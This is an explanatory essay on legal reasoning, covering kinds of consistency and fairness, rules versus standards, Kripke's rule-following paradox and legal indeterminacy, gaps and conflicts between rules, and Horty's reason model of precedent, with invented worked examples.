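# Can legal reasoning be made consistent and fair? Rules, fairness intuitions and automated decisions

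## What would it mean for legal reasoning to be consistent and fair?

Legal reasoning is how people apply general law to reach a decision about a particular person or dispute. Judges do it when they decide cases, but so do tax officials, police officers and benefit clerks, and most of it happens outside court. People generally want it to be fair. They also want it to be consistent, so that the result does not depend on which official handles the case. Aristotle joined the two demands in a maxim that lawyers still repeat, "treat like cases alike." But people who disagree about whether the law is consistent or fair often mean different things by those words.

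Much of the law that officials apply comes from statutes and precedents. A *statute* is a text that a legislature has enacted. One American statute required people renewing certain land claims to file their papers "prior to December 31". A man named Locke filed on December 31, and the land office turned him down. In 1985 six justices of the Supreme Court sided with the office, though almost everyone agreed that Congress had meant to include the last day of the year. A *precedent* is an earlier decision that a court follows because it exists, even if the judges would now decide differently. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who tells Locke's story in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), compares precedent to the argument of a younger child who demands a privilege at the age when the older one got it. The parent feels the force of that argument only when there is some good reason to treat the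 two children differently.

Statutes and precedents can contain both rules and standards. A *rule* is a norm whose condition an official can check without judging its purpose, such as "no one under 17 may drive". A *standard*, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves the evaluation to whoever applies it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) points out that people learn a standard's precise implications only once a court or agency has ruled, so drivers under a standard have to guess. In the 1990s, Montana replaced its fixed speed limits with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. Police officers and judges disagreed greatly about what was prudent, enforcement varied widely, and the state's supreme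 court struck the law down as too vague.

### Several things called consistency, several called fairness

*Logical consistency* means that the same body of law never both permits and forbids the same act. A town's laws are inconsistent if its fire code requires shops to keep the back door unlocked and its security ordinance requires them to lock it. *Like treatment* means that cases that are alike in the relevant respects get the same outcome, whoever decides them. The town can still achieve this if every judge resolves the conflict in favour of the fire code.

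*Repeatability* means that a single decision-maker, given the same case again, decides it the same way. Suppose one judge always gives eight years for a certain kind of armed robbery and another always gives twelve. Both judges are repeatable, but the robbers are not treated alike. The law doesn't contradict itself either, if the statute allows any sentence from eight years to twelve. *Coherence* means that judgments that each seem right alone still seem right side by side. A schedule of damages might list plausible sums for a lost finger and a lost eye, and only a reader who compares the two will notice that the finger is worth more. Courts could apply that schedule identically for decades, and their awards would still be incoherent.

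Fairness divides in a similar way. *Fair procedure* means the decision-maker hears both sides and has no stake in the result, while a *deserved outcome* gives people what they are due. Either can occur without the other, since a scrupulous trial can convict an innocent person and a judge who tosses a coin can reach the right verdict.

*Equal treatment* means that the law puts nobody in a worse position than others without a relevant reason. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined officials enforcing a law that bars Black people from public parks. They punish only people who broke the law, and only after a fair trial. Hart saw no absurdity in calling this an unjust law, justly administered. The procedure is fair and the application is consistent, but the law itself denies equal treatment. Waldron (1991), in *The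 Substance of Equality*, quotes the opposite case from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler treats everyone equally by boiling all his subjects in oil and then jumping in himself.

The last notion, *equal error across groups*, means that a system makes mistakes at the same rate for each group. A court might hear everyone properly and apply the same test to all, yet still wrongly refuse bail to harmless defendants from one district at twice the rate of those from another. Statisticians have expressed this notion in several formulas, which can conflict.

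### Which likenesses count

Aristotle's maxim to treat like cases alike does not specify which similarities are relevant. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. Until someone has settled which similarities matter, Hart wrote, the maxim "must remain an empty form". Under a law against murder, it should matter whether a killer is insane but not whether the killer has red hair, and the maxim alone gives no reason for that difference.

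Hart thought that an official applying a law can usually tell which similarities count, because the law itself specifies them. Someone criticising the law can't rely on it in this way. Sometimes the law's purpose shows which similarities count. If a statute exists to relieve poverty, for example, need is obviously the relevant characteristic. But people with different basic moral outlooks may also disagree irreconcilably about which human characteristics should matter in law.

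Precedent makes even the official's task harder, because two cases are almost never identical. Justice Potter Stewart dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, a case about contraception, but in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973 he accepted *Griswold* as binding and applied it to abortion, which plainly differs from contraception. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that following precedent largely means deciding to disregard such differences, even relevant ones, and so creating similarities between cases more than finding them. On his view, judges do this for the sake of stability and a common body of decisions.

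The law professor Peter Westen went much further than Hart. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), he argued that once we know which likenesses count, the principle of equality adds nothing. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, we would have to treat everybody the same. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in a respect that morally matters, and to know which respect that is, we must already have a standard for who should get what. We can then give everyone who meets the standard's condition the treatment it prescribes, and the maxim means only that we should follow the rule. Westen wanted lawyers to give up the language of equality altogether because he thought it caused confusion and wasted effort.

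This view is partly right. If the police break up Black citizens' marches but leave white marchers alone, the Black marchers want their right to march, and they would not be satisfied if the police broke up everyone's marches.

Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, objected that Westen had held equality to a test that rules also fail. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Suppose a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. The word "speech" doesn't settle whether the constitution protects this act, so a judge has to ask whether it is more like denouncing the governor in public or more like hanging a person, and that is a judgment about like cases. So if equality is empty because it depends on something outside itself, rules are empty too. Burton thought this result was absurd and showed that Westen's method was wrong. His objection works well for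 a word like "speech". It has less force against "under 17", which a clerk can apply with only a birth certificate and a calendar, even if every general word has some unsettled margin (Hart's "open texture").

Waldron made what looks like the stronger reply, because he first conceded most of what Westen had said. Grant that in any dispute the real question is which rule to adopt. How should we choose the rule? Waldron's example came from the Iraqi missile attacks on Israel in 1991, when, as he described it, the government gave gas masks to its citizens and not to people in the occupied territories, on the ground that there were not enough to go round. "Equal masks for all" is no help when masks are short. But compare three possible rules:

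- *Citizens first.* This offers non-citizens nothing at all.
- *Rescue workers first.* Everyone who goes without a mask still gains a little, because the people who might save them are better protected.
- *The most vulnerable first.* If people without a sealed room face a 50% risk of harm and everyone else faces 10%, masks can bring the first group down to roughly the level of the second.

The idea that a government owes equal concern to everyone it rules counts against the first of these but can support either of the other two. Waldron admitted that it does not settle the choice between those two. Westen, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, argued that "equal concern for everyone" means no more than "concern for everyone", so the word "equal" adds nothing. Waldron granted that one could make the same point without the word, but he saw no reason to drop it. People have long used "equality"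 to deny that some human beings are worth less than others, and that denial rules out some laws.

Neither reply covers cases in which the reasons allow more than one outcome. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, imagined two armed robbers whose crimes are identical in every relevant respect, and supposed that any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be justified. The first robber gets 10 years and the second gets 12. By assumption, 12 years is not too harsh, and no rule forbids it. Any complaint the second robber has can therefore rest only on the comparison with the first, so a requirement to treat like cases alike would add something here that the underlying rule does not contain.

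Marmor thought the complaint had some weight, but not much. Matching sentences would ease the suspicion that a judge was biased, but published reasons and appeals might do that as well or better, and a biased judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. He also saw no value in letting would-be robbers predict their sentences exactly. But he may have given the complaint too little weight. The second robber would serve two more years than the first for no reason anyone could give him, and a right of appeal may not make up for that.

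### Why every rule gets some cases wrong

Whoever writes a rule has to decide in advance which similarities between cases will count, and has to choose ones that an official can check. A minimum driving age, for example, is meant to keep unsafe drivers off the road. Legislators use age because it correlates fairly well with safety and is much easier to establish. The correlation is imperfect, so the rule will be both *over-inclusive* (it covers cases outside its purpose, such as the careful sixteen-year-old) and *under-inclusive* (it misses cases within its purpose, such as the reckless adult).

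Better drafting can reduce the problem but not remove it. Legislators could make the rule's purpose the law ("only safe drivers may drive"), but that is a standard and would bring back Montana's problem. They could add exceptions, but they cannot foresee every situation, and a rule that covered them all would be too complicated to guide anyone. Aristotle noticed that general laws go wrong in particular cases through no fault of the legislator. His remedy was *equity*, correcting a general rule in a case where following it would be unjust.

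Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, pointed out that if officials may set a rule aside whenever it serves its purpose badly, they have only a rule of thumb. A rule constrains them only if it gives them a reason to follow it even in those cases. He defended this on statistical grounds, because officials who may depart from a rule will correct some of its mistakes and add some of their own. He asked whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten.

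In an invented example, 100 would-be drivers are aged 16, of whom 80 are unsafe, and 100 are aged 18, of whom 10 are unsafe. An age limit of 17 refuses all of the younger group, including 20 safe drivers, and admits all of the older group, including 10 unsafe ones. That is 30 mistakes in 200 decisions. Instead of the age limit, an examiner could test everyone, with equal accuracy for safe and unsafe drivers.

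| Who decides | Safe drivers refused | Unsafe drivers licensed | Mistakes in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 17 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Examiner who is right 80% of the time | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Examiner who is right 90% of the time | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Age limit, but the 80% examiner may exempt sixteen-year-olds | 4 | 26 | 30 |

The examiner has to be right more than 85% of the time to beat a rule that everybody knows is wrong about 30 people. The last line of the table, which bears most directly on Schauer's question, shows what happens if the 80% examiner keeps the age limit and exempts only sixteen-year-olds who seem safe. The examiner will exempt 32 of them, of whom only 16 are safe. The total stays at 30 mistakes, but the number of unsafe drivers on the road rises from 10 to 26. The examiner will have believed that each of the 32 exemptions corrected an injustice. Decision-makers tend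 to underestimate how often they are wrong, which is why Schauer thought it reasonable for them to bind themselves to rules in advance.

Rules do not always produce fewer mistakes. With the 90% examiner, the same power to make exceptions cuts the mistakes from 30 to 20. Schauer himself said that the result depends on which officials a society has and what they are deciding. Counting mistakes also treats them as equally bad, but a legislature might reasonably think it worse to let an unsafe driver on the road than to keep a safe one off it. Some arguments for rules are about who should decide rather than about accuracy. The American constitution sets a minimum age of 30 for senators, and Schauer argued that most people would say the choice does not belong to Congress, even if Congress could pick a better number.

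The total number of mistakes also doesn't show who bears them. The age limit refuses all 20 safe sixteen-year-olds and none of the 90 safe eighteen-year-olds. The 80% accurate examiner wrongly refuses a fifth of the safe drivers in each group, 4 of the younger and 18 of the older. The examiner makes more mistakes overall but is fairer than the age limit if fairness means equal error rates across groups.

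## Can a written rule settle how it applies?

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that the wording of a rule, even one as plain as "no one under 17 may drive", cannot determine how it applies, so everyone who applies a rule adds something that is not in the text. If they are right, two officials could sincerely follow the same rule and treat like cases differently, and nothing in the text would show which of them was wrong.

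### Plus and quus

The most radical argument for this view comes from the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) of Ludwig Wittgenstein, as the American philosopher Saul Kripke read it in 1982. Kripke used an example from arithmetic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now tells you that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have answered 5. According to the sceptic, you have been following a rule called *quus* all along:

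- If x and y are both below 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules, so your past answers cannot show which one you were following. The same problem arises with numbers other than 57 and 5, because endlessly many rules fit all your past answers but give different answers to the next sum.

Kripke thought the sceptic's claim was wrong ("no doubt it is false"). But if it is wrong, some fact about you must make it true that you meant plus. Kripke asked what that fact could be, rather than how you know that you meant plus. He assumed that your memory and your arithmetic are perfect.

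He went through about ten answers. You might say you learned to add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. But this explains the rule for adding by a rule for counting, and your past counting also fits endlessly many rules. Perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 whenever one of the heaps held 57 marbles or more. If you offer a rule for interpreting "count", the sceptic will reinterpret that rule in the same way.

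You could instead say that perhaps you mean plus simply because you are disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime, so a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers would fit your dispositions equally well. People are also disposed to make systematic mistakes, which this account would treat as correct answers under some other rule. His main objection was that a rule is supposed to settle what you ought to say, and a disposition shows only what you will say.

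You might finally insist that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke called this desperate, because it doesn't explain how a finite mind can be in a state that already covers infinitely many sums. The philosopher Crispin Wright found it less mysterious, because ordinary intentions are often like this. For example, a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses has an intention that covers any number of future trespassers.

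Kripke's own answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to ask when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, instead of looking for a fact that makes this true. They are entitled to say it when that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If a customer hands over a slip for five red apples and the grocer counts out five, each can say that the other means five by "five". A person who had lived alone on an island since birth would have nobody to disagree with, so whatever seemed right to that person would be right.

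This probably doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community, like a single person, has given only finitely many answers, so its record fits quus-like rules just as well. And if agreement is the only test, whatever seems right to the community is right.

Other readers think Kripke stopped too early in the text. Wittgenstein stated the paradox in section 201 of his book, and in the next paragraph he called it a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". On this reading, the regress begins only if we assume that understanding a rule always means attaching an explanation to it. A walker who has learned to use signposts usually goes the way a signpost points without interpreting it. John McDowell, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker all read Wittgenstein this way, but McDowell thought such a practice has to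 belong to a community, while Baker and Hacker thought one person's regular habits could be enough.

None of these philosophers thought a lawmaker could prevent every strange application of a rule by adding words, but they disagreed about what else prevents such applications.

### From arithmetic to the courts

In the 1980s the American law professors Mark Tushnet, James Boyle and Charles Yablon used the argument to challenge the idea that judges apply the law neutrally. Arulanantham reconstructs their reasoning in *Breaking the Rules?* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1998) as follows. Nothing fixes how a word applies to a new case, so language is indeterminate. Legal rules are made of language, so they are indeterminate too. When judges claim that a rule compelled their decision, something else must have produced it, such as their politics.

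A New York case of 1889, *Riggs v. Palmer*, seems to illustrate this. A man murdered his grandfather and then claimed the property left to him in the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The sceptics thought that if a court could make an exception to a clear statute, it could make one to any statute.

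Anthony D'Amato, another law professor, also relied on Kripke to conclude that the law never requires one outcome rather than another. Pannier (2000), in *D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy*, argued that Kripke's argument fails and that D'Amato's fails with it. Pannier added that if D'Amato were right, an honest executioner would have to tell a prisoner who asked whether the law really required the execution that the law never requires anything.

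Brian Langille, Gene Smith and Andrei Marmor replied that the sceptics had misunderstood Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein took it for granted that people can add, talk and follow instructions. He was attacking the theory that a rule in the mind determines every step they take in doing so. If that theory fails, we should give it up without doubting that people can do these things. Langille thought the same was true of law, where a settled practice determines what counts as following a rule.

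Arulanantham agreed that the sceptics had misread Wittgenstein but thought they could still win the argument, because Wittgenstein's criticism applies to legal rules and his solution does not. The solution works for arithmetic because people add without having reasons and don't feel they need any. If a pupil keeps asking why 1,002 comes after 1,000 when we count in twos, we eventually run out of explanations and say, "This is simply what I do." A judge can't say this to the losing side in a lawsuit, because the state is about to use force against them. In a democracy, the losers can perhaps accept the result if they had some say, as voters, in making the rule that decided the case, but they had no say in the judge's unreflective sense of how the rule applies.

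This is a good argument about difficult appeals, and Arulanantham said he was concerned with court decisions, not stop signs. But if the argument about plus and quus worked against legal rules at all, it would work against stop signs too. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, considered a law that requires motor vehicles to stop at red lights. Suppose someone drives a blue Mercedes through a red light on a Tuesday. It is logically possible that blue Mercedes are not motor vehicles on Tuesdays, but this possibility, like the possibility that we are all brains in vats, makes no difference to what anyone does. The driver may reasonably ask why the town has traffic lights, and the town should have an answer. Solum saw no point in also asking the town to justify why everyone takes the rule to cover blue cars on Tuesdays.

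*Riggs* doesn't support the sceptics' argument about language either. The judges understood the statute, and the court admitted that its words, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. The dispute was about whether the court had to follow them. *On Law and Legal Reasoning* (Atria, 2001) contrasts law with games. A baseball batter who argues that he should get a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole is joking or doesn't understand baseball, but a lawyer who argues that a murderer should not inherit is making a serious argument, and whether it succeeds depends on the legal system. So it can be uncertain whether a court will make an exception to a clear rule, but the quus problem isn't the reason.

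### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart had a more modest doubt about rules. In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, he imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that every general word has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and in *The Concept of Law* he called this feature of rules their *open texture*. A judge can simply apply the rule to the core cases, but has to use discretion in the penumbra because the rule doesn't settle those cases. Hart accused the American realists of exaggerating how much of the law was like this, since a rule can be unclear about roller skates and still clearly cover cars.

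The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller denied that words alone could settle even the core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought we could not tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was using the truck to show that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

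Fuller's second example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger is asleep, but the statute seems aimed at the man with the blanket. Fuller concluded that we should look for the objective of a whole provision rather than the standard meaning of a single word.

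These examples are less damaging to Hart than they first appear. The truck is a puzzle only because everyone can see that it is a vehicle. If the word had no settled meaning apart from the rule's purpose, the purpose would have nothing to conflict with. Fuller showed that a court may have good reason not to apply the ordinary meaning. Whether it should depart from that meaning is a further question. Legal systems differ on this, and researchers have since tested ordinary people on it with versions of the vehicles rule.

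Appealing to the rule's purpose does not remove the uncertainty either. The town may have banned vehicles to keep the park quiet, keep its air clean or protect children. A truck on a pedestal makes no noise or smoke, but children might climb on it and fall off. A written purpose, such as "keep the park safe", also consists of general words that have doubtful cases.

### Bald tyres

Some doubtful cases are matters of degree. Suppose the law forbids people to drive on bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. But if we repeat that step often enough, it follows that no tyre ever becomes bald and that nobody can break this law. This is a version of the *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The conclusion is obviously false, but philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

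According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, the second premise is false because there is an exact point at which losing one more molecule makes a tyre bald, although nobody can know where it is. According to other theories, no such point exists, because the meaning of "bald" leaves some tyres unclassified.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott holds that vague laws are indeterminate in borderline cases, so a judge who has to decide one has no single right answer to find. He therefore rejects the epistemic theory, which seems to guarantee that there always is one. Without a right answer, the judge will decide arbitrarily to some degree, which might seem to threaten the rule of law. Endicott responds by revising that ideal so that it requires judges not to depart from the reason of the law, even where the law does not determine a result.

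Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, objects that facts about language do not settle what judges may do. The law could allow judges to decide borderline cases either way even if a word has an exact boundary that no one can know, and it could require them to proceed as if there were a boundary even if there is none. In either case, the public may see the decision as arbitrary and lose confidence in the courts. Silk seems to be right, at least about treating like cases alike, because two judges who can't identify the boundary may draw it in different places, whether or not it exists.

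Lawmakers sometimes have good reason to leave a word vague. In an example that Silk takes from the philosopher Scott Soames, a judge must decide whether a skateboard is a vehicle under a town's rule. The judge has a reason to let skateboards in if the town passed the rule to reduce pollution, but a reason to keep them out if it did so because people were colliding on crowded paths. Legislators who cannot agree about skateboards, or who know little about them, can leave the question to a court that will know more.

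They can also make the rule precise by replacing "bald" with a minimum tread depth in millimetres. Doubt will then remain only about tyres too close to the limit for the gauge to measure reliably. But the limit will be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, like the minimum driving age.

### Competing ways to read a statute

The law can leave a judge with a choice even when every word is clear. Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, begins by listing the reasons a judge may legitimately use, which include sources such as statutes and precedents, accepted ways of interpreting those sources and of classifying the facts, and the reasoning that leads from rules and facts to a decision. If all these reasons together can justify more than one outcome, the law on that point does not determine the result, and something else must explain the judge's choice.

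On methods of interpretation, Leiter cites Karl Llewellyn, a leading American realist. In 1950 Llewellyn arranged the accepted maxims for reading statutes, known as *canons*, in opposing pairs. Under one canon, a statute cannot go beyond its text, but under the opposing canon, a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. A judge in *Riggs* could use the first canon to give the murderer his inheritance or the second to refuse it, and could find respectable precedents for either.

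This is a better argument for the realists than the one from plus and quus, because lawyers really do argue in this way and really do win with both kinds of canon. But its scope is limited. Opposing canons lead to different results only when the text and the purpose of a statute point in different directions. Someone who drives through the park as a short cut will lose under either. A legal system may also rank its canons, or give one of them up. (Conflicts between the rules themselves are a separate problem.)

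### How much of the law is unsettled?

The sceptics often wrote as if all law were indeterminate. Solum tested this claim by comparing every order a judge could conceivably make in a case, however ridiculous, with only those results that fit the statutes, precedents and other legal materials taken as a whole.

- The law is *determinate* in that case if the second set contains exactly one result.
- It is *indeterminate* if the two sets are identical, so that anything goes.
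- It is *underdetermined* if the law excludes some results but leaves more than one.

The law is not always indeterminate, because many cases are easy. A homeowner who eats ice cream in her own kitchen has broken no law, and Solum observed that the first paragraph of his article did not slander the novelist Gore Vidal. Mark Kelman, whose work on criminal law is discussed in *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law*, maintained that even easy cases turn out to be indeterminate when we look closely, because courts unconsciously leave out the arguments that would lead to the opposite result. But it is hard to imagine an argument that would make the homeowner's case indeterminate.

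Some sceptics challenged the constitutional requirement that a president be at least 35, which looks like one of the clearest rules in American law. Girardeau Spann suggested that its underlying principle might be maturity, in which case a court could admit a precocious 34-year-old. Solum replied that even then the rule would exclude an immature child of eleven, so Spann had shown at most that the law was underdetermined, meaning that it rules out some outcomes without settling on one. Solum thought the same was true of the hardest cases, because the judge will still rule for one of the parties and not for someone outside the case.

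Leiter thought that Solum made far too much of this distinction. If the law allows a judge to decide for either side, it is little comfort to the loser that the law rules out absurd outcomes. Solum accepted that the law underdetermines the results of "many, but not all, actual cases". Leiter also complained that examples like the paragraph about Gore Vidal are too easy. We learn very little about whether the antitrust laws are clear from an article that obviously does not violate them. He was right on both points. Like treatment depends on whether the law leaves room for either side to win, and we can learn that only from cases to which the rule might plausibly apply.

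A realist can also accept that many cases are predictable but deny that rules make them so. No judge will sentence a jaywalker to death, but Arulanantham points out that on the realist view this is because judges would find it morally or politically unthinkable. That may be true of jaywalkers, but it doesn't explain age limits well. If a legislature raises the driving age from 17 to 18, clerks will start refusing licenses to 17-year-olds on the day the change takes effect, even though nobody's politics or sense of fairness has changed overnight.

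Tushnet retreated to a narrower claim, that the law is indeterminate in every interesting case, including every case the Supreme Court decides. Solum replied that the Court chooses most of its cases because the law is unclear. Lower courts also tend to hear unclear cases, since opposing parties who can both predict the result of a trial have little reason to pay for one. Llewellyn had noticed this himself, and described the disputes that reach the courts as "self-selected for their toughness". The selection is imperfect, because some defendants fight hopeless cases to delay payment.

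An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose officials apply a benefit rule to 100,000 people. The rule gives a single answer for 99,000 of them and allows officials either to pay or to refuse the other 1,000. If one in a thousand of the clear cases and one in five of the open ones go to court, judges will hear 99 clear cases and 200 open ones. The rule will then be unsettled in about two-thirds of the cases judges hear, but in only 1% of the cases officials decide.

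Both would be describing their own work accurately. But there would also be 800 people with open cases who never went to court. One office could pay everyone in its share of these cases, and another could refuse everyone in its share, without either breaking the rule.

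## Can a body of statutes and precedents be free of contradiction?

Unclear rules give officials too little guidance, but clear rules can also cause problems when two of them demand opposite things. Legislators seldom check a new statute against everything already in force, and courts add thousands of decisions every year, so it would be surprising if no statutes or decisions conflicted.

### Gaps and conflicts

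In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin set out a method for finding gaps and conflicts in legal rules. They listed the properties that matter to a legal question, combined them into every possible case, and checked what the rules implied for each one. A *gap* is a case for which the rules imply no answer, and a *conflict* is a case for which they imply incompatible answers. Two rules can produce both. Suppose a library lets anyone with a ticket borrow books but forbids anyone who owes a fine to borrow them. The rules conflict for a ticket holder who owes a fine, and they leave a gap for someone who has no ticket and owes no fine.

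| | Owes no fine | Owes a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ticket | May borrow | May borrow and may not borrow (conflict) |
| Has no ticket | No answer (gap) | May not borrow |

*Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems* recounts how Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that the principle that the law permits whatever it does not forbid does not make every legal system complete. Lawyers sometimes cite this principle to deny that gaps exist. If "permits" means only that no rule forbids the act, the principle is true, but it doesn't help the librarian decide whether to hand over the book. The visitor without a ticket already knew that no rule forbade borrowing. If "permits" means that some rule grants permission, the principle is false of this library. The library could adopt it as a third rule, much as many countries have done for criminal law, but someone would have to decide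 to do so.

Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón have defended a version of the lawyers' view. They argue that the rules directing judges are always complete, even if the rules for everybody else are not. For example, a judge can dismiss any claim that no law supports. This ensures that every lawsuit ends, but the library's own rules still have a gap.

Conflicts are more troublesome than gaps because, in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. "She may borrow" and "she may not borrow" would together imply that the library must close on Tuesdays. Lawyers don't reason like this, because they have ways of choosing between the two rules.

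### Rank, date and specificity

Lawyers settle most conflicts between rules with three tie-breakers. A rule from a higher source beats one from a lower source, so a statute can override a clause in a private contract. A later rule beats an earlier one from the same source. A specific rule beats a general one.

These tie-breakers can conflict. When a new town by-law contradicts an old national statute, the by-law is more recent but the statute ranks higher, and courts normally go by rank. Date and specificity are harder to order. Suppose a statute of 1990 lets blind people take guide dogs into restaurants, and a statute of 2020 bans all animals from restaurants without mentioning guide dogs. Courts often presume that legislators did not mean a general rule to repeal an earlier specific one, but they drop this presumption if there are signs that the legislators did. The judges then have to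 argue about what the 2020 statute was for.

The tie-breakers may also fail to resolve a conflict. If the library's committee adopted both of its rules on the same day, rank and date can't decide between them. Specificity can't either, because some ticket holders owe nothing and some people who owe fines have no ticket, so neither rule is a special case of the other.

With three rules, the tie-breakers can even send us round in a circle. Suppose the library later sets these loan periods:

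- 2001: students under 18 may keep books for four weeks.
- 2010: everyone must return art books after one week.
- 2020: students must return books after two weeks.

The librarian goes by specificity where it applies and by date otherwise. When a 17-year-old student borrows an art book, the 2001 rule overrides the 2020 rule because it is more specific. The 2020 rule overrides the 2010 rule because it is later, and the 2010 rule overrides the 2001 rule for the same reason, so each rule is overridden by one of the others.

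### How logicians represent exceptions

Logicians developed *defeasible logic* to represent rules that have exceptions. In this logic, a rule supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. We find all the rules whose conditions the facts meet and draw a conclusion only if each rule against it is outranked by a rule in its favour.

Suppose the library ranks its rule about fines above its rule about tickets, and adds an even higher rule that people who dispute a fine in writing may borrow. Ann has a ticket, so the librarian concludes that she may borrow. The librarian withdraws that conclusion after learning that Ann owes a fine, and restores it when she produces a letter disputing the fine. In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion, so the library would have to write every exception into the ticket rule. Defeasible logic lets each exception stand as a separate rule,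 which is one reason some programmers use it to write statutes as code.

It also stops a contradiction from spreading. If the library has not ranked its rules about fines and tickets, neither "may borrow" nor "may not borrow" follows, and the conflict implies nothing about unrelated matters such as Tuesdays. No loan period follows for the student with the art book either, so someone with authority still has to decide which rule comes first.

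### Precedents as rankings of reasons

Courts can supply rankings of this kind by deciding cases. The philosopher Horty (2025) explains how with a household example. Jo and Jack have two children and agree to respect each other's decisions about them. One night Emma, who is nine, asks to stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up because she is nine. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing. He has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework. Max complains that, according to Jo, children of nine or over may stay up.

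Max is right if a precedent lays down a strict rule. Most legal theorists would let Jack *distinguish* the two cases, which means narrowing Jo's rule so that it no longer covers children with unfinished homework. Joseph Raz and the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson put two limits on this power. Jack may only add conditions to the rule, and the narrower rule must still produce the original result in Emma's case. He could not replace Jo's rule with "girls may stay up", because that would let a seven-year-old girl stay up. He also could not require a finished dinner, because then Emma would have had to go to bed. But it is not obvious why Jack should accept these limits if he can think of a better rule that breaks them.

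Horty's answer, the *reason model*, describes a case by its *factors*, the facts that favour one side or the other, rather than treating the precedent as a rule. A court gives one or more of the winner's factors as its reason and, by deciding the case, ranks that reason above all the loser's factors. Later courts may decide as they like as long as they do not reverse a ranking.

| | For staying up | Against | Decision | Ranking |
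|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | Nine or over, chores done | Dinner unfinished | Yes, because of age | Age above dinner |
| Max | Nine or over, chores done | Dinner unfinished, homework unfinished | No, because of homework | Homework above age and chores together |

Jack has not reversed anything, because Jo never compared age with homework. Suppose a week later Max does his homework but skips his chores and leaves his dinner. Jack cannot use the dinner as a reason to refuse, since Jo ranked age above it.

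The *result model*, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also describes, would allow Jack to refuse. Under it, a precedent binds only if every difference between the cases makes the new one at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. Max's case is weaker than Emma's because Emma had done her chores. The reason model constrains Jack more because Jo did not rely on the chores.

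Horty proves that the reason model allows exactly the decisions a court can reach by narrowing rules within Raz and Simpson's limits. This gives Jack a reason to accept the limits, because keeping to them is the same as respecting the rankings Jo has already made.

### A consistent outcome always exists

The reason model also guarantees that a court can always decide a new case without introducing a contradiction. Suppose the precedents so far contain no reversals. In a new case, let P be all the factors for the plaintiff and D all the factors for the defendant.

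1. The court considers deciding for the plaintiff, giving the whole of P as its reason. If this reverses no earlier ranking, the court has found a consistent outcome.
2. If it does reverse one, then some earlier court decided for a defendant because of a reason R. All the factors in R are also in D, and the plaintiff in the earlier case had every factor in P, and perhaps others.
3. The court can therefore decide the new case for the defendant because of R. This ranks R above P, but the earlier court had already done so. The new decision adds no new ranking and so reverses none.

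So judges never have to contradict a precedent unless their predecessors contradicted each other. This is a real result, but a weaker one than it might seem.

Often either outcome is consistent with the precedents. Suppose a seven-year-old cousin comes to stay, does her chores and leaves her dinner. Nobody has compared chores with dinner, so Jo could let her stay up and Jack could send her to bed. Whichever parent she asks will settle the matter for every later child. There are 1,024 ways to settle ten independent open questions like this, all consistent. Two courts could start from the same precedents, follow them all and end up with very different law because their cases arrived in a different order.

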